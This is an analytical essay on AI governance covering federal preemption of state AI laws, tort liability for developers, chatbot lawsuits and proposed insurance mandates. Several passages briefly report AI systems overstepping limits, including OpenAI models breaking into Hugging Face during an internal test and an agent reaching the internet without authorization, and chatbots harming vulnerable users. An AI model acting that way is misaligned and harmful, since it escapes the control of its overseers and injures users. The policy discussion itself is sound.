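President Trump tried to curb state AI laws before Congress had agreed on a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

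An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Congress has passed no general AI safety statute that would create such a conflict. Broadband Breakfast reported in June that the administration's push had stalled in the courts. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed a separate attempt to preempt state AI laws through the Federal Communications Commission.

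The order can still weaken state laws indirectly. A governor who expects to lose broadband money may veto a bill, and a developer that expects a court to strike down a law may delay spending on compliance. In the earlier model, the order lowers p, the chance that a developer is penalized for breaking the law, even while the law remains in force.

### One national rule or state experiments

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, so it is weak evidence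 of what a few laws on catastrophic risk would cost.

Other arguments for a national rule are better. A stolen or escaped model can do harm in every state, and federal agencies have classified information about weapons and hacking that state officials usually lack. Qualified auditors are scarce, so it would be wasteful for several states to license them separately and order overlapping inspections of the same company. A national law would also protect people in states that never pass one.

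However, the patchwork is less burdensome than industry's figures suggest. New York copied most of California's definitions, and the laws affect only a few companies, most of them very rich. California's law has already revealed problems that later laws can fix, such as its narrow definition of a reportable incident. A federal ceiling would end most such experiments in the three areas, just as audits are beginning.

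A federal minimum standard with one federal licence for auditors would keep most of the benefits on both sides. States could demand more from a developer but accept the same auditor's work where the requirements overlapped. Industry would probably still object, because developers would remain subject to the rules of the strictest large state.

Even a developer that supports state regulation may want Congress to limit it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. Yet Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill, which later leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have preempted so much state law, thezvi doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

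### The Congress that sits from January

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. Besides the floor, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The current bill never left committee and will lapse with this Congress, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

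A Democratic majority makes the floor more likely to pass the House, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could then veto the bill. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which a floor would not provide. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats are 11 votes short in the Senate even if they all vote together. A new AI safety caucus in the House has members from both parties, but only about two dozen so far.

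State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more states in November. Even if Trump signed a federal law early in 2027, the first compliance audits would not be due for a year. Adequacy assessments would be due at least a year after the government licensed its first IVO, so Illinois's audits could begin before those assessments.

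## Liability for harm

Whatever Congress decides about audits, people injured by an AI model can already sue its developer for compensation under tort law. Tort law has no revenue threshold and does not require developers to sign up, so in principle it covers Meta and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) as fully as OpenAI.

The prospect of paying damages can change a company's decisions before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm. If the developer expects to pay for all of it, the expected cost is $5 million. A $1 million precaution that halves the risk cuts that expected cost by $2.5 million, so the company has a reason to take it even if no official knows about it. In the earlier model, S is the damages and p is the chance that a victim sues and wins.

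### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the injury.

Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger. He wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way.

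Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a production fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Lawyers often call it strict liability, but a design claim usually depends on whether a safer design was worth its cost, a test close to negligence.

The choice between negligence and product liability affects which dangers the law covers. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that product liability fits poorly when a developer stores weights carelessly, releases them openly or uses a model in-house. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so negligence would be a more natural claim than product liability.

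### When a company owes a precaution

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care. A company owes a precaution when its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without eliminating it, P is the reduction in probability. Juries rarely see the formula, and under California's standard instructions they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula shows what kind of argument each side has to make.

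Ramakrishnan offers invented numbers that can be applied to the security of a model's weights. Without precautions, there is a 2% chance of a disaster costing $200 billion. Basic security costs $10 million and reduces the chance to 1%. Advanced security costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5%, while comprehensive security costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1%. Going from advanced to comprehensive costs an extra $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. The earlier steps prevent even more harm per dollar, so under Hand's formula the developer has a duty to provide comprehensive security.

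### Harm larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns. If it has assets A and faces a harm H with probability q, the expected liability it weighs is

q × min(H, A)

and not q × H. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example has assets of $5 billion, so it would lose $5 billion in a $200 billion disaster. The table shows its choices under strict liability.

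| Security (millions of dollars) | Cost of security | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 2,000 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 200 | 5 | 205 |

The developer chooses basic security, which saves it $145 million compared with comprehensive security but leaves other people with $1.8 billion more expected harm. A developer that could pay the full $200 billion would choose comprehensive security.

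Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a company near insolvency a better incentive than strict liability, because a careful company can avoid paying damages. In this example, whether that holds depends on how much security the court requires. If a jury would accept advanced security as reasonable, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million total for basic security. But if the court requires comprehensive security, as Hand's formula does, compliance costs $200 million. That is twice what the developer could expect to lose by doing nothing, so it chooses basic security instead.

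In December 2025, Trout tested whether AI developers were judgment-proof by asking if they could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups might not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic much depended on whether investors would put in more money. Reversing an earlier view, Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main distortion and that the race for market share mattered at least as much. That conclusion is even more plausible now that OpenAI's valuation has risen from $300 billion to $1.25 trillion.

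The finding doesn't extend to the most extreme harms, because Trout based the $20 billion on the limits of insurance, not the size of the danger. In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, a little below the value that US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the loss would be $10 trillion. That is five times what Anthropic was worth when it listed, and a company's shares would be worth far less after it caused such a disaster. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer, a larger one costs it nothing more. So liability can give the richest developers a financial reason to avoid a disaster at the lower end of California's definition, such as one causing $1 billion of damage, but it becomes weaker as the disaster gets worse.

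### Causation, misuse and missing evidence

A victim who proves that a developer was careless must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a test, for example, the victim must show that the test would have found the fault and that the developer would then have held back the model. Weil thinks that the opacity of AI models will make this difficult to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the burden of proof in similar situations. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for instance, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Ramakrishnan also proposes letting a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a model encouraging a user's suicide.

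Plaintiffs may not even be able to trace harm to a particular open-weight model. A developer can log what users do with a model on its own servers, but nobody keeps such records for downloaded copies, so victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore find open release safer for itself, although it is riskier for others. Under negligence law, a court might at least treat the decision to release the weights as careless.

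A court can hold a developer liable for a criminal's misuse of its model if the misuse was foreseeable and a reasonable safeguard would have prevented it. Ramakrishnan opposes making developers pay for misuse even when they took reasonable care, because many of a general-purpose model's benefits go to other people. A company that paid for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit might withhold models that do more good than harm.

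Liability can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities, the safety practice they most need to adopt. If a test finds a danger, future plaintiffs can use the result as evidence that the company knew about it. This can expose the company to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish and deter. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of knowledge would still increase the damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or neutral experts must be able to ensure that developers investigate risks before release. Liability therefore works better alongside a law requiring testing than as a substitute for one.

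### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Developers have no financial reason to fear a lawsuit over human extinction, because nobody could sue afterward. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, and that courts should therefore charge developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

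Under the proposal, strict liability would spare victims from having to identify the precaution a developer should have taken, and punitive damages would add the expected cost of the catastrophe the developer had risked. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of an accident causing $50 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe causing $5 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $500 million per release. Only one release in 50 leads to a lawsuit, so a court would have to award $25 billion in punitive damages in each lawsuit to make developers bear the whole risk.

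Current law is far from this. In the summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that punitive damages now require malice or recklessness and that no court has based them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 500 times as large. Weil expects the change is more likely to come from legislatures than from courts. With a statute, developers would also know what to expect before the first accident.

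Even with a new statute, someone would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. METR could not confidently rule out a higher risk after studying Anthropic's internal report, and a jury would know less. If the estimate in the example were ten times too low or too high, the award would be $2.5 billion or $250 billion instead of $25 billion.

Small accidents may also be a poor guide to large ones. Weil accepts that the threat of damages won't deter developers who don't expect a smaller accident to come first. Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil proposes basing punitive damages on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer would pay a large sum only if the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in principle, but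 the court would have to estimate that connection as well.

Ramakrishnan disputes the case for strict liability too. Weil argues that a developer can be liable under negligence law for how it builds a model but not for building one at all. Ramakrishnan points to drug cases in which courts have said a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and sees no reason a court couldn't say the same about releasing an AI model.

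They also disagree about how much to expect from tort law in general. Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung called it a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. That is true of liability with Weil's reforms, but the gap-filler description is more accurate under existing law, at least for catastrophes.

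### What the lawsuits have changed

The best-known suits so far are about chatbots and vulnerable users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play characters. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes to block sexual dialogue with minors the day she sued. The timing suggests a connection, although the company must have begun preparing the changes earlier.

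A year later, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The announcement followed several lawsuits (Fortune, 2025), but the company credited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents (Neowin, *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*). The lawsuits were probably one cause among several. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle the Garcia case and others. The terms are not public (IBTimes UK, *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*), so these cases did not establish how much care a developer owes.

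OpenAI's changes followed a similar pattern. On August 26, 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT's alleged role in his death. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, explained that the company had meant to describe its safety work later, but "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* promised parental controls within a month and described the work as "already underway". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) reported that the controls launched on September 29. OpenAI's account therefore suggests that the cases made it disclose its plans sooner, but it doesn't show that the lawsuit caused OpenAI to build the controls.

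For two other changes, the main evidence that liability played a part is timing. OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages followed what 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* describes as a wave of news stories and lawsuits. In October 2025 OpenAI also updated the default model to respond better to people in distress. It measured a 65% to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Bad publicity and the company's own concern could explain this update just as well as fear of damages.

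Officials can sometimes get changes without a lawsuit. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canadian regulators demanded a change from OpenAI, which had flagged the alleged attacker's account the year before but had not told the police. OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

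### State suits that reach frontier development

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. On September 28, Uthmeier asked that court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and third-party approval. The state argues that, under Florida's consumer protection law, it need only show that it will probably win, without separately proving irreparable harm (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

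OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models three days before the motion, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion therefore cannot have caused the pause. The June lawsuit could have contributed, but the agent that reached the internet without authorization on September 20 is a more obvious reason.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) describes claims that the company misled consumers and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) adds that the complaints cite cybersecurity incidents as well as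 harm to users. OpenAI answered that it had added protections for young people and would keep improving its safeguards. So far, no product change has been publicly tied to these suits.

### From consumer harm to catastrophic risk

Lawsuits over chatbots put pressure on developers partly because the facts are unusually favourable to the victims. The victim is identifiable, a chat log may record what the model wrote, and the company can afford the damages. The publicity also threatens the company's sales. Someone harmed by a pathogen designed with a stolen model might have no log and not know which company to sue. The changes that followed the chatbot suits, such as parental controls, also do nothing to protect model weights from theft or contain a model during a test.

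Some of the cases do involve harm to people who were not the developer's customers. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft by the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman. The suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her and himself. If the estate wins, developers will have to account for at least some harm of this kind.

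The suits could also improve how companies decide to release models. Several complaints allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation for GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, into one week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google product. Plaintiffs could find out whether that is true during discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. A company that slowed its reviews to avoid such claims would also have more time to test for dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan cites research from other industries suggesting that harm to a company's reputation from litigation can deter it more than the money it has to pay in damages.

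The orders that Florida and the eight other states want would address frontier risks much more directly. But the states are relying largely on laws against deceiving consumers. A judge could find that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety and order it to change its marketing without restricting its research. Stopping a company from training models anywhere would be a much bigger step for a single state court. The evidence so far suggests but doesn't prove that liability has changed consumer products, and claims about its effect on catastrophic risk are mostly predictions.

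### A safety framework in front of a jury

In a negligence case, a developer's published safety framework can be evidence of the care it owed. A developer can hardly argue that a danger was unforeseeable if it identified that danger in its framework, and it will struggle to argue that a precaution it committed to there was impractical. The victim then has to show that the developer skipped the precaution and that this caused the injury.

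Courts generally let a jury consider a company's own rules but don't treat every breach of them as negligence. If they did, a company could reduce its liability by promising less. Other developers' frameworks can be evidence too. If most of them include outside testing before release, a developer that refuses to allow it has to explain why. But industry custom isn't conclusive. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

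A developer can use the same documents in its defence. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI cited its testing and its public safety scorecard as evidence of reasonable care. That gives a company a reason to do real tests and publish the results, but also another reason to keep its framework vague.

### New liability rules and proposed shields

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If a defect and a criminal's actions together cause the damage,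 the manufacturer remains liable for all of it. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim against its importer or its authorized representative in the EU, which could help them against Chinese labs.

The directive has large gaps for catastrophic risk. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. If an AI model shut down a hospital, injured patients could sue under the directive, but the hospital could not recover its own losses. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

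In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue for negligence involving AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that fall outside the product rules, such as a hospital's claim for its own losses, therefore still depend on each country's law.

Two US Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Foreign developers would need an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. The RISE Act, from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes made by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. To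 qualify, a developer would have to publish certain technical information about its model, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them before then.

State legislators have also considered limiting developers' liability in exchange for compliance. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body had certified their model. SB 53 became law without liability provisions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) counts this omission among the concessions in a bill that industry lobbying weakened. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) warned that the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws could remove emerging forms of accountability and leave a regulatory vacuum.

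A shield could be a strong lever because it rewards even a reluctant developer for adopting a specific practice. It would also make costs more predictable and reduce the fear that a test will produce evidence for a future lawsuit. But it removes the financial reason to do more than the standard requires. In the weight security example, a developer able to pay the full $200 billion would choose comprehensive security to limit its liability. If basic security earned complete immunity, the same developer could spend only $10 million and leave others to bear $2 billion of expected harm.

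## Insurance requirements

A developer that fears lawsuits can pay an insurer to bear part of the damages. The insurer could then lose money if the developer is careless, so it has a reason to ask how the developer tests and secures its models. A law requiring developers to buy insurance would in effect make insurers private regulators. Developers would still need to be legally liable for harm, because a company that can never owe damages has nothing to insure. Comments in Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this point against the idea that insurance alone could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

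### How a premium can change a developer's choice

An insurer can charge riskier clients more, refuse to cover a company until it adopts particular controls, send inspectors, and reject a claim if the company broke the policy's terms. It can also require the client to pay the first part of any loss. Insurers do these things for profit, since each accident prevented after they sell a policy saves them money. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick, and how car insurers after the Second World War paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags.

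The weight security example from the discussion of liability shows how a premium could affect an AI developer's choices. The developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion disaster, so on its own it chooses only basic security. Suppose a law requires it to carry $20 billion of insurance, and the insurer sets the premium equal to its expected payout.

| Security (millions of dollars) | Cost of security | Premium | Developer's own expected loss | Total |
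|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Basic | 10 | 200 | 50 | 260 |
| Advanced | 50 | 100 | 25 | 175 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 20 | 5 | 225 |

The developer now chooses advanced security, which halves the expected harm to everyone. It still doesn't choose comprehensive security, because neither it nor its insurer would bear $175 billion of the possible loss. The improvement also depends on the insurer knowing how well the developer protects its weights. If the insurer can't tell and charges every client the same premium, the premium no longer affects the developer's choice, and it goes back to basic security.

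### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make a company more careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example of a release with a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, liability gave the developer a reason to spend $1 million on halving the risk. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, the developer can skip that precaution and leave the extra risk with the insurer.

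Trout therefore argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's loss prevention outweighs the care that clients stop taking because they are covered. Evidence from other industries is mixed. In the studies Trout cites, pollution insurance sometimes increased harm from small, frequent releases, but it seems to have reduced the risk of catastrophic ones, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks.

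Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance and would probably gain from a mandate. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, which Trout finished before joining the company.

### What insurance could correct in frontier AI

If developers already took the right amount of care, insurance could only reduce that care. So Trout first looks for reasons developers take too little care, and finds several that an insurer might correct.

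The race for market share pushes AI developers to release models quickly. An insurer gains nothing when its client releases a model a month before a rival, but it loses money if the rushed model causes a disaster, so it can insist on tests that the client would prefer to skip. Such requirements help most if the client's rivals have to buy cover on similar terms.

An insurer that covers every developer also benefits when rivals copy one company's safety research, since it saves money on each client that adopts a better technique. Trout compares this to fire insurance. A company that insures a whole street takes into account the benefit that one fireproof roof brings the neighbours, which the homeowner ignores.

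Developers also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", because the public blamed the whole industry. Anthropic similarly warned investors in its October 2026 filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Each developer therefore benefits from the others' precautions, but is tempted to rely on them instead of taking its own.

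Finally, Trout argues that young companies and their founders tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. In a race, the company most willing to move fast may well be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have more experience with catastrophes and are legally required to hold capital to cover them. But an overconfident company is unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily, which is one of Trout's main arguments for a mandate.

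### What decides whether insurers prevent harm

Even insurers that can reduce harm may find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits, which Trout considers the most serious way the approach could fail. In cyber insurance, for example, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the client so that nobody could use them to prove negligence. This lowers the insurer's costs but makes the next attack more likely to succeed. Trout proposes requiring more disclosure and imposing strict liability for catastrophes, which would leave less to dispute in court.

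The size of a risk also affects how closely insurers examine it. If accidents are small and frequent, an insurer can sell limited cover and use the claims to work out what to charge, but if a single claim might ruin it, it has to study the danger in advance or refuse to cover it. Large policies also justify the expense of inspections. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Frontier AI suits this scrutiny because it is mostly concentrated in a few large companies, but the technology changes quickly and some of the worst dangers involve criminals, whom insurers have struggled to deter.

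Most of the successful cases involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Savings from fewer accidents go back to the customers, and members put pressure on each other. Specialist insurers also do well because they can hire experts. A market with many competing insurers tends to do worse, because an insurer that pays for safety research may lose the client it made safer to a rival.

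Under negligence law, a single insurer that covered every developer could limit its payouts by keeping the whole industry's safety standards low, because industry custom influences what courts consider reasonable care. It would want laggards to catch up, but it might oppose research showing that every developer should do more.

### Two ways to write a mandate

Trout uses these findings to contrast two possible laws.

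| | Worse mandate | Better mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms | A wide range, including small product accidents | Named catastrophic risks only |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
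| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Only insurers with strong finances, and no pure captives |

A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. If the law accepted captives as meeting the insurance requirement, the largest developers would in effect insure themselves, and no outsider would inspect anything.

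Insurers may be unwilling to sell the cover that the better mandate would require. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few would offer perhaps a few hundred million dollars of cover, with annual premiums of 6% to 10% of that amount, but that the market would probably fail well before $2 billion. Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. This is a pool that insurance companies would have to join, and it would give developers higher premiums and a less friendly relationship.

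At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A discount on that premium would do little to change the developer's behaviour. If a test delayed a release at a cost of $100 million, as in the earlier example, the insurer would have to halve the premium to make the test worthwhile. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, because under a mandate an uninsured developer could not legally operate. In the earlier model, R would then be the developer's entire business in that jurisdiction.

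That is roughly the power of a licensing authority, and Trout would prefer to give it to a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Trout points out that no single member would control the board. But the mutual would have only four or five large members, who could all agree on undemanding rules or make it hard for a new competitor to get cover. US law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. A government that passed such a mandate would still need to check the mutual's standards.

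### Pooled cover for nuclear power

Nuclear power is Trout's main precedent. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, made them liable for accidents, and promised government money for losses beyond what insurers could pay. Insurers responded by pooling their capacity in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants that do badly.

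The pool's premiums turned out to be informative about accident risk. A 1981 study calculated from them that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an accident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth. Estimates derived from premiums are rough because premiums also cover an insurer's costs and profit, but these are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

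The evidence on whether insurance prevents accidents is harder to interpret. American Nuclear Insurers already covered the industry when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Afterwards, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer sells policies only to the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. But the accident had also frightened the operators, and the government could take away their licences. In one case, the institute forced out a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Without that regulator, the institute would have had much less influence.

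Before the accident, Congress had also tried to give operators a shared interest in safety. From 1975, each had to contribute to the cost of a large accident at any operator's plant, but only after it happened. Operators didn't start policing one another seriously until they had suffered an accident and were paying premiums in advance. This suggests that a law requiring AI developers to share the cost of a disaster afterward would do less for safety than one requiring them to pay every year.

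Private cover has also stayed limited. American Nuclear Insurers offers little more than it did in 1957, after adjusting for inflation, so its success applies to only part of the risk. Other operators and the public bear the rest.

### The disappointing record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging precedent, though in some ways a closer one. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market, hoping insurers would learn which defences worked and reward clients for using them. The market grew, but law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that it did little to improve security.

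Insurers mostly assessed clients with long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Thorough technical inspections cost more and annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer. So most insurers based premiums on a client's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

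Cyber insurers also had little data, because victims kept most attacks secret and attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which summarises their August 2025 paper, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that most of these problems will be at least as bad for AI. Companies hide many AI failures, few insurers employ people who can judge a model's safety, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help clients limit lawsuits without making their systems much safer, and would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports.

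Trout gives a more favourable account of cyber insurance. Insurers now scan some clients' systems continuously instead of sending an annual form, and they have agreed on several controls to require. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Cyber insurance has also been profitable. Even in 2017, a year with two major global attacks, insurers' claims and legal costs came to about 32% of premiums.

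Insurers can profit by charging enough in total, without making any client safer. Trout accepts this but argues that crude premiums would still slow the AI industry, because a company that deployed its models more widely would pay more. That may be true of OpenAI or Google, but a premium based on revenue would be close to zero for a lab without sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, however dangerous its models were.

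### Exclusions and specialist policies in 2026

Insurers are preparing to stop covering AI in their ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for much of the US market, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and property damage. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to any "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone.

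Many insurers that have filed for the right to exclude AI haven't used it yet. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it requested, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they exclude AI. By contrast, cyber insurers now often cover AI failures explicitly, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) notes that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 of such a claim. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers currently fall under policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

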